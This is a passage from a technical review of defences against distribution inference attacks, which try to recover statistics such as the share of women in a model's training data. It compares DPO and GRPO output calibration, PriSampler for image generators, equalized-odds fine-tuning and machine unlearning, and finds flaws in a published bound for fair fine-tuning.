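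Neither method needs the private data, but GRPO used more computing time than retraining would have. GRPO took two to five hours on four graphics processors, while fine-tuning a model on 6,500 exchanges took two to three hours on two. DPO took less than half an hour on two processors, perhaps a fifth of the computing time needed for retraining.

### Results with the original prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the defences on LLaMA-1-7B with ChatDoctor and on Qwen-2.5-7B with MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations. The target for ChatDoctor was 50% women. For MedCalc-Bench, the secret was the share of tasks that used a certain equation for kidney function. The true share was 3%, 5% or 7%, and the target was 5%. They used nine target models for each combination of dataset and fine-tuning mode, three for each true ratio.

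They compared DPO and GRPO with two simpler defences. The first, subsampling, deletes records to reach the target ratio and then fine-tunes again, as in the resampling defence that Suri and colleagues tested. The second changes the temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are. The table shows the results for full-text fine-tuning, with attack errors as fractions, so 0.035 means 3.5 percentage points.

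| Defence | ChatDoctor: counting error | ChatDoctor: word-frequency error | ChatDoctor: F1 | MedCalc: counting error | MedCalc: word-frequency error | MedCalc: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.841 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 37.4% |
| Subsampling | 0.139 | 0.134 | 0.845 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 34.9% |
| Temperature | 0.092 | 0.289 | 0.802 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 30.9% |
| DPO | 0.174 | 0.069 | 0.842 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 36.8% |
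| GRPO | 0.136 | 0.082 | 0.841 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 37.0% |
| Guessing the target | 0.130 | 0.130 | – | 0.013 | 0.013 | – |

On ChatDoctor, both new defences made the counting attack no better than guessing. They also weakened the word-frequency attack, but it still clearly beat guessing. Only subsampling brought both attacks close to guessing.

The unchanged F1 score is weak evidence that the defences preserve the model's performance. It measures how similar a model's reply is to a real doctor's, and LLaMA-1 scored 0.846 before any training on ChatDoctor data. Accuracy on MedCalc is a better test, since fine-tuning raised it from 17.1% to 37.4%. DPO and GRPO lowered it by less than one percentage point. Subsampling lowered it by 2.5 points, probably because it deletes so much data. If 3% of a set of 3,000 tasks use the kidney equation, there are only 90 such tasks, so the owner has to cut the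 set to 1,800 tasks to raise the share to 5%. But accuracy varied by about four points between the subsampled models, so the 2.5-point drop could be due to chance.

The results for answers-only fine-tuning are hard to interpret, because counting was no better than guessing even without a defence. On MedCalc, the undefended models used the kidney equation so often that counting was wrong by 21 points. GRPO moved the outputs to the 5% target, which was close to the true value, so the attacker's error fell to 2 points. On ChatDoctor, the error from using word frequencies rose from 0.100 without a defence to 0.139 with DPO and 0.288 with GRPO.

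An error well above that of guessing is not a sign of extra protection. DPO's counting error of 0.174 on ChatDoctor suggests that the models overshot the target of one half. An estimate can be further from the truth than from the target by at most the distance between truth and target, which averages 13.3 points over the nine models. DPO's estimates were on average 17.4 points from the truth and 4.3 points from the target, a difference of 13.0. The difference can be this close to the maximum only if nearly all of the models trained on 30% or 70% women reached or passed one half. Models trained mostly on men therefore probably generated slightly more women than men, and models trained mostly on women slightly more men. An attacker who knew this would infer that the majority in the training data was the opposite of the majority in the generated text.

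GRPO seems to have the opposite weakness. Its difference was only 10.0 points, so some models stopped short of one half. The stopping rule makes this likely, since a model that starts at 0.7 can stop at 0.53 and one that starts at 0.3 can stop at 0.47. The attacker can generate enough texts to detect such a gap if models with the same true ratio end up at about the same output ratio.

### Why the words still gave the ratio away

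Huang and colleagues had a reason to expect that fixing the ratio would also disrupt the word-frequency attack. If a share $r$ of a model's invented patients are women, the frequency of a word $v$ is

$$f_v = r\, f_{v \mid \text{woman}} + (1-r)\, f_{v \mid \text{man}}$$

Suppose the defence changes only $r$, and every model writes about women in the same way as the others, and likewise about men. Setting $r$ to one half then gives every model the same word frequencies, whatever its training data, so the attack fails.

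The word-frequency attack did not fail, and an imperfect $r$ can't be the whole explanation. The DPO models had overshot, which should have misled an attacker who counts words at least as much as one who counts patients, yet the word-frequency error was only 0.069. The models must therefore have differed in how they wrote about women or men, or in the texts where the patient's sex was unclear, which the defence ignores. The defence adjusts only the ratio, so it leaves such differences in place. They are plausible, because one model learned to write about women from 1,950 exchanges and another from 4,550.

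The protection was weaker when the attacker used new opening prompts. In the main test, the attacker used the same prompts that the owner had used for DPO and GRPO training. Huang and colleagues also tested four others, including two reworded greetings and two that described a scene, such as a patient walking into a clinic. Averaged over the four, the counting error was 0.042 without a defence, 0.076 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO, so counting was again more accurate than guessing. With a prompt that asked the model to imagine a consultation, GRPO raised the error only from 0.026 to 0.046.

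An owner could train on more prompts or set a separate target for each, but an attacker can always write a prompt the owner didn't include. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) sets separate targets for fairness, requiring a model's stories to have equal numbers of women and men in each profession rather than on average across professions.

### An attacker who recalibrates

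In all of these tests, the attacker interpreted the defended model as if it had no defence. Temperature is the simplest example of what a better-informed attacker could do. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers changed the temperature of Llama-3 models after full-text fine-tuning and recounted the female patients.

| True share of women | Count at temperature 1 (normal) | At 0.5 | At 1.5 | At 3.5 |
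|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% | 20.0% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 44.7% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| 70% | 69.6% | 86.9% | 64.5% | 68.7% |

At a temperature of 0.5, an attacker who sees a count of 20% and takes it literally is wrong by ten points, because the true share is 30%. But the counts are still in the right order, and an attacker who knows the temperature can run shadow models at the same setting to learn the true share that each count corresponds to. The lower temperature also widens the gap between the highest and lowest counts from 34 to 67 points, which could make the models easier to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that this defence may fail against an attacker who knows the temperature or holds the weights.

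The same correction could work against DPO and GRPO. The next table shows how the frequency of each of five words correlated with the true share of women on the new prompts. A correlation of +1 or −1 means that the ratio can be calculated exactly from the word's frequency, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Word | No defence | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| his | −0.93 | −0.66 | +0.54 |
| he | −0.91 | −0.64 | +0.45 |
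| himself | −0.92 | −0.71 | −0.31 |
| her | +0.92 | +0.92 | +0.90 |
| female | +0.80 | +0.15 | −0.45 |

Most of the correlations became weaker, and after DPO three of them changed sign. This misleads an attacker who has learned the old relationship. Suppose that "his" appears in 20% of the texts from an undefended model trained on data with 30% women, and in 10% for a model trained on data with 70% women. After the defence, the figures are 14% and 16%. An attacker using the old scale would read these as 54% and 46% women, so both models would seem close to the target. An attacker who has applied the same defence to the shadow models knows the new scale and would read them as 30% and 70%.

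A reversed correlation of 0.54 is as useful to this attacker as an ordinary one of the same size, because the size of the correlation measures how large the difference between ratios is compared with the random variation between models trained at the same ratio. A meta-model can also combine many words with correlations like this.

The word "her" hardly needs correcting. If the attacker uses a straight line to predict the ratio from the frequency of "her", a correlation of 0.92 reduces the root-mean-square error to $\sqrt{1 - 0.92^2} = 0.39$ of what it would be without the model. For true ratios of 30%, 50% and 70%, the error falls from about 16 points to about 6. This estimate is rough because each correlation was probably based on only nine models, and an attacker would have to find the line from shadow models.

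Huang and colleagues report no test with defended shadow models, in the main experiments or the appendix. Such a test would be feasible with DPO, which would take less than an hour on two processors for each of their 35 shadow models per dataset and mode. They also do not test an attacker who sees the weights.

Research on membership inference suggests that an adaptive test could change the result considerably. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends such tests for every defence. Results in *RelaxLoss* (2022), which presents a training method meant to hide which records a model has seen, show why. Attackers unaware of the defence were right 50% to 51% of the time, about chance, while attackers who trained shadow models with the same defence were right 54% to 84% of the time. The defence still helped, since these adaptive attackers did worse than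 they would have against undefended models, but it protected less than the first figures suggested.

### Evidence for the weak form of the conjecture

The ChatDoctor results support the weak form of the conjecture, that an edit which defeats some attackers will leave others able to infer the property. DPO and GRPO defeated counting with the original prompts, but a second existing attack, which had not been adapted to the defence, still beat guessing. Stock and colleagues found the same pattern in small classifiers, and these results extend it to a large language model, with a realistic ratio as the secret and attackers who see only outputs. However, the evidence comes from one dataset. On MedCalc, both attacks were so close to guessing after the defence that the results from the nine models are inconclusive.

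The results are almost no evidence for or against the strong form, which holds that removing a property must make the model much less useful, because these edits reduced accuracy only slightly but did not remove the property. A more thorough edit might or might not reduce accuracy further. The obvious next experiment is to reward the model for matching word frequencies as well as the ratio, then test it against new attackers.

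A model is protected if the attacks' estimates do not depend on the true ratio, even if those estimates differ from one another. Huang and colleagues' remark that it is "generally infeasible" to align every attack to the same target therefore does not support the conjecture. The subsampled models came closest to this protection in the experiments, which suggests that the difficulty is in producing such a model by editing. The comparison is incomplete, however, because no attacker adapted to subsampling.

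### Balancing an image generator

A second defence of this kind changes only how the model generates its outputs, not its weights. Hu and Pang (2023), in *PriSampler*, studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image or a table of records. Counting also works well against these models. The attacker's estimates were less than one percentage point from the truth for Census records and at most seven points away for photographs of faces.

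The simplest remedy is to discard surplus outputs, but this is wasteful. If 10% of the generated faces are men, the owner has to throw away 80% of all images to reach equal numbers. PriSampler instead turns each sample into a man or a woman on demand. The owner first generates many images, saves a half-finished version $x_t$ of each, and uses a classifier to label the finished ones. A linear support vector machine, a method that separates two groups with a flat boundary, then finds the direction $h$ that best separates future men from future women among the half-finished images. To generate a new image, the sampler pauses at the same step and computes

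$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha h$$

A positive $\alpha$ gives a man and a negative one gives a woman. The sampler then removes the remaining noise as usual. The owner gets a ratio of one half by producing equal numbers of men and women.

| Data | Protected property | True share | Attacker's estimate, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | men | 67.1% | 67.4%, 50.0% | F1 79.6, 79.2 |
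| Bank customers | under 30 | 16.8% | 16.6%, 50.0% | F1 75.8, 69.3 |
| Faces | men | 30% | 28.0%, 50.4% | FID 25.6, 40.0 |
| Faces | men | 20% | 19.2%, 51.0% | FID 24.9, 46.8 |

F1 here measures how well a classifier trained on the generated records performs on real data. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. Hu and Pang attribute the worse FID to a loss of variety. Part of the difference in FID is unavoidable, because they compared the images with the training data, and a balanced set of faces has to differ from a set with 30% men. Diffusion models trained with differential privacy did much worse. On the smaller set of faces, with 1,000 images, they produced almost nothing recognisable and had an FID of 446.

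The estimates of almost exactly 50% show that the sampler hits its target, but not that an attacker who measured something else would fail. For faces, the owner and the attacker used the same classifier, just as they used the same prompts in the ChatDoctor experiments.

*QuanText* criticises PriSampler for changing only the secret attribute and not those that correlate with it. In the Census records, for example, sex correlates with family role, a column with entries such as "husband" and "wife". For tables, PriSampler makes its change after the records have been fully generated, so it probably alters the sex column and leaves most of the others unchanged. An attacker could then ignore the sex column and estimate the original sex ratio from the number of husbands.

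The shift may also leave evidence of the original ratio in the images. It moves every half-finished image by the same distance, so those that were already becoming men end up further on the male side of the boundary than those that were becoming women. If the training data had 30% men, about 30% of the final male faces would be in the first group. The later steps may reduce the difference, but an attacker could look for two groups among the male faces and estimate their sizes. For one type of model, Hu and Pang set $\alpha$ to 220 when the true share was 10% men and to 140 when it was 50%, so the size of the shift could also reveal something about the true share. They argue that knowing about the defence would not help an attacker, but they did not test this.

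PriSampler gives no protection once the owner releases the model. It leaves the trained weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can generate samples with an ordinary sampler and count how many have the protected property. Hu and Pang leave attacks that read the weights directly to future work.

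## Fine-tuning under a fairness constraint

A classifier's errors can reveal which group its training data came from. A model trained only on men's records will probably make more mistakes about women, and an attacker who runs the loss test guesses that the training data came from the group on which the model performs better. The owner can't prevent this by setting an output ratio to one half, because a classifier doesn't generate patients or faces. In 2026 Naidu proposed removing the difference in performance by training the finished model further until it treats both groups alike.

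### Equalized odds

One definition of equal treatment, demographic parity, requires a model to give positive answers equally often to both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that this forbids even a perfect predictor if the groups differ in the true outcome, such as how often people repay loans. They proposed equalized odds instead. Write $Y$ for the true label, which is 0 or 1, and number the two groups 0 and 1. Let $r_a(y)$ be the share of positive predictions among the members of group $a$ whose true label is $y$. Equalized odds requires

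$$r_0(y) = r_1(y) \quad \text{for both values of } y$$

For $y=1$ the two sides are true positive rates, such as the share of high earners that the model classifies correctly. For $y=0$ they are false positive rates, such as the share of low earners that it classifies as high earners. The equalized-odds gap, $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$, is the larger of the two differences between groups. If a model correctly classifies 80% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women, and misclassifies 10% of low-earning men and 5% of low-earning women, the gap is 0.2. The gap is zero for a perfect predictor, and also for a model that gives everyone the same prediction.

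Naidu's method starts from a model trained on one group, say men. The owner collects labelled records of women and adds some of the old men's records, equal to 20% of the number of women's. Replaying old data in this way keeps the model from forgetting what it learned about men. Training then continues from the existing weights and minimises

$$L + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{EO}}$$

where $L$ is the ordinary error and $\lambda$ is usually 1. The owner accepts the result if the model's accuracy on men and on women differs by at most 10 percentage points.

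### The bound and its proof

Naidu's main theorem states that an attacker's advantage is at most $\Delta_{\text{EO}} \cdot W$. The weight $W$ measures how much the two candidate populations, $D_0$ and $D_1$, differ in composition. If women make up a share $s_0(y)$ of the people with label $y$ in $D_0$ and a share $s_1(y)$ in $D_1$, then

$$W = \sum_{y} \Pr[Y=y]\,\big|s_1(y) - s_0(y)\big|$$

It is 1 if one population is all men and the other all women, and 0 if the two have the same make-up.

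The proof looks at people with one label $y$. Let the model give positive answers to a share $p_0$ of the men among them and $p_1$ of the women. With $s_0$ and $s_1$ short for $s_0(y)$ and $s_1(y)$, the overall rates of positive answers in $D_0$ and $D_1$ are $(1-s_0)p_0 + s_0p_1$ and $(1-s_1)p_0 + s_1p_1$. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$(s_1 - s_0)(p_1 - p_0)$$

The second factor is at most $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ in size, and averaging over the two labels gives $\Delta_{\text{EO}} \cdot W$.

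The algebra is correct, but it compares one model's answers on two test populations. In the distinguishing game, a coin flip determines the training data, so there are two possible models, each with its own $p_0$ and $p_1$, and the attacker must work out which one the owner released. The proof starts by replacing the advantage with the difference in one model's answers, and nothing justifies that step.

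Suppose every model that starts from men's data ends up with a true positive rate of 0.9 for both sexes, every model that starts from women's data ends up with 0.8 for both, and all of them have a false positive rate of 0.1 for both. All the models satisfy equalized odds exactly, so by the theorem every attacker's advantage should be zero. But an attacker who submits 1,000 high earners gets about 900 positive answers from a model that started from men's data and about 800 from one that started from women's. With a cut-off at 850, the attacker is wrong less than once in 10,000 attempts. A single query is enough if the first kind of model always answers yes and the second always answers no, and these models also satisfy equalized odds.

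Published attacks also contradict the theorem, which Naidu also applies to undefended models. For training data with 50% or 20% women, $W$ is about 0.3. Since $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ cannot exceed 1, the theorem implies that no attacker can be right more than about 65% of the time, however unfair the model. Suri and colleagues' attack that compares output probabilities was right 89.8% of the time at these ratios. Their version that used only labels, averaged over ten ratios, was also right more often than the theorem allows.

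Naidu also argues that the bound is tight, using a model that always answers no for one group and yes for the other. For this model, $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ and $W$ are both 1. But if training produces this model regardless of which group the data came from, the attacker learns nothing, so the advantage is zero.

The theorem limits the attacker's success in a different game, where the attacker knows the model, sees one prediction about a person drawn from either $D_0$ or $D_1$, and guesses which population the person came from. If the two populations have the same share of positive labels, the attacker's advantage is exactly the difference between the model's rates of positive predictions on the two populations, and the bound holds.

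This game resembles attribute inference, where fairness does help. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) studied attackers who infer a person's race or sex from a model's prediction about them. A prediction that is independent of sex cannot reveal it, and two standard fairness methods protected against these attacks in their experiments. But hiding a customer's sex in each prediction is a separate problem from hiding how many women were in the training data, and they note that earlier work had found that fairness conflicts with privacy in other respects, including distribution inference.

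### When the groups have different base rates

The proof has a second gap, because its last step uses the same $\Pr[Y=y]$ for both populations. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) reports that 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in the older Census data earn more than $50,000. A model with a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for both sexes satisfies equalized odds exactly, but gives positive answers to about 25% of these men and 16% of these women. So even the difference that the proof is about can be well above zero when $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ is zero.

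Accuracy differs too. The same model is right about 80.7% of men and 86.6% of women. Zhao and colleagues prove that under equalized odds the accuracy gap is

$$|\pi_1 - \pi_0| \cdot |\text{FPR} - \text{FNR}|$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the two groups' shares of positive labels, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. In the example this is 0.197 × 0.3, or 5.9 points.

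Naidu derives an equivalent formula and acknowledges that further fairness training cannot remove this part of the gap. The paper also states, incorrectly, that when the groups' base rates differ, this part disappears only if the model is no better than random. A model with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups has no accuracy gap, because it misclassifies 10% of positives and 10% of negatives.

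### The experiments

Naidu tested the method on six datasets, starting each time from a model trained on a single group. ACS Income covers 195,665 Californians, and the task is again to predict who earns more than $50,000. The other tasks are to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend (COMPAS), whether a loan applicant is a good risk (German Credit), whether a face belongs to someone over 30 (UTKFace), whether a law student will pass the bar exam (LSAC), and a person's occupation from a short biography (Bias in Bios). Each result is an average over ten runs.

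| Data | First group, then second | Accuracy gap, before and after | $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$, before and after | Runs with a gap of at most 10 points, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | men, women | 14.3%, 2.5% | 78.0%, 4.3% | 10 |
| ACS Income | white, non-white | 15.3%, 3.7% | 78.6%, 5.5% | 10 |
| COMPAS | African-American, Caucasian | 2.0%, 3.4% | 37.5%, 15.4% | 10 |
| German Credit | men, women | 14.0%, 6.0% | 28.8%, 17.3% | 8 |
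| UTKFace | White, non-White | 7.1%, 5.5% | 17.7%, 15.5% | 10 |
| Bias in Bios | men, women | 5.2%, 0.9% | 9.1%, 8.3% | 10 |
| LSAC | men, women | 74.3%, 8.8% | 99.9%, 11.8% | 6 |
| LSAC | white, non-white | 49.8%, 25.2% | 99.9%, 68.7% | 0 |

The method mostly works for making these models fairer, but it lowers accuracy for the first group. In ACS Income, accuracy fell from 79.6% to 75.7% for men and from 79.7% to 71.1% for white people. In COMPAS, it fell from 68.2% to 63.8% for African-American defendants. The drop in German Credit was less than a percentage point.

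The accuracy gap is smaller than $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ in every row, which Naidu counts as support for the theorem. This follows almost from arithmetic alone, because a model's accuracy is an average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases. If the groups have equal base rates, their accuracies cannot differ by more than $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$. With a stronger penalty on ACS Income, $\lambda = 5$, $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ fell to 1.3% but the accuracy gap rose to 10.8%, and the supposed bound failed in eight of ten runs. The heavy penalty may have pushed the model towards giving everyone the same answer, which would make $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ zero but leave an accuracy gap equal to the difference in base rates.

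The COMPAS results are also a problem for a second theorem, that fine-tuning reduces the attacker's advantage whenever it reduces $\Delta_{\text{EO}} \cdot W$. This product is only an upper bound on the advantage, so reducing it does not necessarily reduce the advantage. On COMPAS, $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ fell by more than half, but the accuracy gap, Naidu's own measure of leakage, rose.

Naidu attributes the small initial gap on COMPAS to similar rates of reoffending in the two groups, but Zhao and colleagues report rates of 52.9% for black defendants and 40.0% for white defendants. More likely, the gap was small because different kinds of error cancelled out. The model's overall accuracy differed by only 2 points between the groups, while its true or false positive rates differed by 37.5. An attacker who looked at the two kinds of error separately would have had a much larger difference to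 exploit.

### From an accuracy gap to an attack

The loss test uses only the direction of the accuracy gap, so the gap's size does not show how well an attacker would do. If models trained first on men are always 2.5 points better on men, and models trained first on women are always 2.5 points better on women, an attacker with enough test records is right every time. ACS Income provides roughly 20,000 test records per sex, and with that many, chance would typically shift the measured gap by about 0.4 points. If both kinds of model are instead 14 points better on women, the loss test is useless.

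Telling these cases apart would require running the game in both directions. Naidu trained on men and then on women, but never on women and then on men, and used the other datasets in only one direction too. The results therefore cover only one of the game's two cases, which isn't enough to calculate an advantage.

The missing direction could matter a great deal, because the last data a model sees could leave their own trace. With 20% replay, women make up 83% of the fine-tuning data for a model that started with men, and the proportions would be reversed for a model that started with women. An attacker who knew the method could infer the first group from that trace. Without any replay, the accuracy gap on ACS Income was 23%, larger than before fine-tuning, because the model forgot what it had learned about men.

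The second attack in the paper is a threshold test with a fixed cut-off, under which any gap of up to 10 points is considered undetectable. Suri and Evans instead chose their cut-off using models that the attacker had trained, so their test could detect much smaller differences. For COMPAS, UTKFace and Bias in Bios, the average gap was already within the 10-point limit before any fine-tuning.

Earlier results on nearly single-group data show that the loss test can be misleading. When Suri and Evans compared Census models trained on data with 0% and 87% white people, the loss test was right 50.1% of the time, their threshold test 92.4%, and the white-box meta-classifier 99.9%, so a defence tested only against the loss test would have appeared unnecessary.

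Naidu varied the share of men in ACS Income from 50% to 100%. Up to 90%, the accuracy gap was at most 1.6 points with or without fine-tuning, and it jumped to 13.9 points only when the data contained no women. Naidu concludes that single-group data are the hardest case and that a defence that works there must also work for mixtures. But Suri and colleagues succeeded on mixtures with a different attack, using similar data, so the loss test loses its signal on mixtures long before the models become indistinguishable.

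Naidu acknowledges that the experiments include no meta-classifiers, and warns that the bound does not protect against white-box attacks or leaks through confidence scores. Naidu still expects fairness training to weaken meta-classifiers, because it makes the model behave more similarly for the two groups. This is doubtful because a meta-classifier compares models with one another and, as the counterexample shows, two models can each be fair and still differ. Fairness training could even make distribution inference easier. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023) links fairness training to greater reliance on stable features, and that reliance to more distribution inference, but does not test fairness training and distribution inference together.

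### When the second group is small

The method did worst on LSAC by race, where the gap remained at 25.2%. There were 17,493 white students and 3,307 others, so the second group was 19% as large as the first. Naidu argues that so few new records cannot correct a model fitted to the first group, and the paper advises owners to make sure the second group is at least a fifth the size of the first.

Group size is probably not the only cause. About 85% of the white students passed the bar exam, compared with about 52% of the others, so a large accuracy gap could have remained even after perfect fairness training. Naidu also left out replay on this dataset. The paper doesn't include an experiment that shrinks the second group while keeping its base rate fixed, which would separate these explanations.

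### Editing or retraining

Fair fine-tuning counts as a post-training intervention because it starts from trained weights, but it is otherwise close to retraining. For ACS Income, it added 100 training iterations to a model that had taken up to 500, and for the faces it added two passes through the data to the original five. It also requires labelled records from the other group, and those records accounted for most of the reduction in the accuracy gap for ACS Income by sex. With replay but no fairness penalty, the gap fell from 14.3% to 4.2%. Adding the penalty lowered it only to 2.5%, but reduced $\Delta_{\text{EO}}$ from 20.6% to 4.3%.

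An owner who wanted only equalized odds could get it without further training. Hardt and colleagues leave the finished model unchanged and adjust its predictions. For each group and each original prediction, the new predictor outputs a positive prediction with a certain probability. A small optimisation problem finds the four probabilities that give both groups the same error rates with the least loss of accuracy. This takes little compute, but it requires knowing each person's group when making a prediction. By Naidu's theorem, the adjustment would reduce every attacker's advantage to zero, but the weights don't change, so anyone who holds them can ignore it.

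Replacing a public model with a fairer one carries a further risk if someone has recorded the old model's answers. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) describes attackers who infer membership and personal attributes more effectively by comparing predictions from before and after such a change. An attacker with enough of the old answers could learn the ratio in the training data by attacking the old model, without using the new one.

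Suri and colleagues discuss adding new records to change a dataset's ratio before training, but point out that owners usually have no spare labelled data because they already train on everything they have. If an owner can get enough records of the second group, retraining from scratch on fixed numbers of women and men is better than fair fine-tuning, because it hides the original ratio from every attacker. Fair fine-tuning requires less computation than retraining but doesn't provide that guarantee.

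## Whether deleting records deletes the statistics

An owner whose training data includes too many men can add women, as in fair fine-tuning, or remove some of the men. Machine unlearning aims to remove records from a model that has already been trained. Much of this research responds to data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which lets people demand that a company erase their data. By then, the company may already have trained a model on it. Some unlearning methods come with a proof that covers every attacker, which an owner hiding a ratio would want, but these proofs cover the removal of records rather than the ratio.

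### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces a model with the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch without the deleted records. Retraining does this by definition, but for a few kinds of model there are methods that take less computation. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored record, so deleting a record from the store immediately removes its influence. For neural networks, the owner can split the data into shards, train a separate model on each, and later retrain only the models whose shards contained a deleted record. This saves a lot of computation when one person withdraws, but deleting thousands of men's records at random will affect every shard, so the owner will have to retrain every model.

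Approximate unlearning settles for a model close to the retrained one. Some approximate methods come with a proof of how close. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined the best-known guarantee. Let $A$ be the training algorithm and $M$ the removal procedure, which may use the trained model, the data and the record $x$ to be removed. $M$ performs $\epsilon$-certified removal if

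$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{\Pr[M(A(D), D, x) \in T]}{\Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in T]} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

for every dataset $D$, every record $x$ and every set $T$ of possible models. An attacker who tries to tell the edited model from a retrained one then has an advantage of at most $(e^{\epsilon}-1)/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$. That is 0.05 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.46 for $\epsilon = 1$. A looser version adds a small allowance $\delta$ to the probabilities.

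Guo and colleagues point out that a model can reveal a deleted record even when its weights are very close to those of a model retrained without it. In a linear model, for example, one weight might depend on a single record and be exactly zero without it. If an edit shrinks that weight from 1 to 0.001, it is very close to its retrained value, but anyone who sees it can tell that the record was in the training data. To prevent this, the model's owner adds a random term to the loss during training. To remove a record later, the owner takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the weights that training without the record would have produced. The random term hides the small error that remains.

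The proof holds for linear models with a penalty on large weights and a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Logistic regression is the standard example. For least-squares regression the Newton step is exact, so $\epsilon$ is zero and the random term is unnecessary. A deep network's loss is not convex, so Guo and colleagues could certify only its last, linear layer. The layers that compute that layer's input features had to be trained on public data or with differential privacy.

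Later work has made only partial progress on this. A 2026 survey of unlearnability and unlearning, *SoK*, reports that certificates of this type still scale poorly to deep networks, because the proofs need convexity. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) describes an earlier method for non-convex losses that sets its noise level from the model's smoothness constant, which is hard to compute for a modern network.

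### From one record to a third of the data

If the owner of a dataset of 10,000 men and 5,000 women deletes a random half of the records, about 5,000 men and 2,500 women remain. Even if the deletion removes all influence of the 7,500 deleted records from the model, the remaining data still has about two men for every woman. To reach equal numbers by deletion, the owner would have to delete 5,000 men from the original dataset, a third of the records.

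A certificate for one record says little about a deletion of this size. When the owner removes $m$ of $n$ records in a single step, Guo and colleagues bound the remaining error by

$$\frac{4\gamma C^2 m^2}{\lambda^2 (n-m)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $C$ and $\gamma$ limit how steep the loss is and how fast its curvature changes. With 15,000 records, going from one deletion to 5,000 multiplies this bound by about 37 million. Deleting the men one at a time is slower but much better, because the errors then simply add up, to about 6,000 times the bound for one record. For a fixed amount of noise, $\epsilon$ grows in proportion. If one removal costs an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, then 5,000 separate removals cost about 6, and the limit on the attacker's advantage is 0.995, which rules out almost nothing.

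These are worst-case figures. Guo and colleagues also calculate a bound from the data at hand, which was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound in their test on handwritten digits. With the data-based bound, a classifier of scene photographs could lose more than 10,000 of its million training images before it needed retraining. Allowing for these deletions lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. But 10,000 images are only 1% of that dataset, and balancing the sexes requires deleting 33%. Once the accumulated error exceeds the budget, their algorithm retrains the model from scratch. Differential privacy has the same difficulty with groups of records. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) notes that it covers the deletion of $m$ records if the training algorithm is private enough for changes of that size.

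If the owner does get a certificate for all 5,000 deletions, it guarantees only that the edited model resembles one trained on the remaining records. As with resampling, the owner therefore has to fix the number of remaining records as well as their ratio. If the other candidate is a dataset of 7,500 men and 7,500 women, the owner would have to delete 2,500 of each at random, leaving 5,000 of each. An attacker's advantage in telling the candidates apart is then at most twice the limit given by the certificate. For least-squares regression, where the step is exact, the advantage is zero, provided that the two populations differ only in their share of women.

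So record deletion can hide a ratio from every attacker, at least in a linear model. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about neural networks. Deletion also saves only a modest amount of computation, since subtracting 5,000 records from a least-squares fit takes about half as much work as refitting on the other 10,000.

### Choosing which records to delete

Distributional unlearning starts from a population instead of a list of people. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, consider an owner who wants to get rid of the influence of, say, profane comments without deleting every one of them. Let $p_1$ be the unwanted distribution, $p_2$ the wanted one, and $p$ the distribution of the data after deletion. With KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the owner needs

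$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \beta$$

so $\alpha$ sets how far the data must move from the unwanted population, and $\beta$ how far they may stray from the wanted one. For normal distributions with the same spread, Allouah and colleagues derive the best possible trade-off. If $K = \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \| p_2)$, then the smallest achievable $\beta$ for any $\alpha$ above $K$ is

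$$\beta = \big(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K}\big)^2$$

With $K = 2$, deleting all the unwanted data gives $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$. An owner who accepts a $\beta$ of 0.1 can reach an $\alpha$ of about 3.

The simplest version of the method measures each unwanted record's distance from the average wanted record and deletes the furthest ones. The table shows what share of the unwanted data had to be deleted. For the simulated numbers, this is the share needed to reach half of the full effect, and for the other data, it is the share needed to halve the model's score on the unwanted data.

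| Data | Unwanted part | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated numbers | one of two similar normal distributions | 65% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | cats | 80% | 50% |
| Jigsaw online comments | comments with profanities | 100% | 85% |
| Text messages | spam | 90% | 75% |

Allouah and colleagues report that the method requires deleting 15% to 82% less data than removing everything unwanted. Its advantage over random deletion is smaller on the real datasets. The method only produces a list of records to delete, so the model's owner must then retrain the model or apply an approximate unlearning method. Reducing accuracy on cats to 20% required deleting 60% of the cat images with retraining, 55% with an unlearning method called SalUn, and 88% with ordinary fine-tuning.

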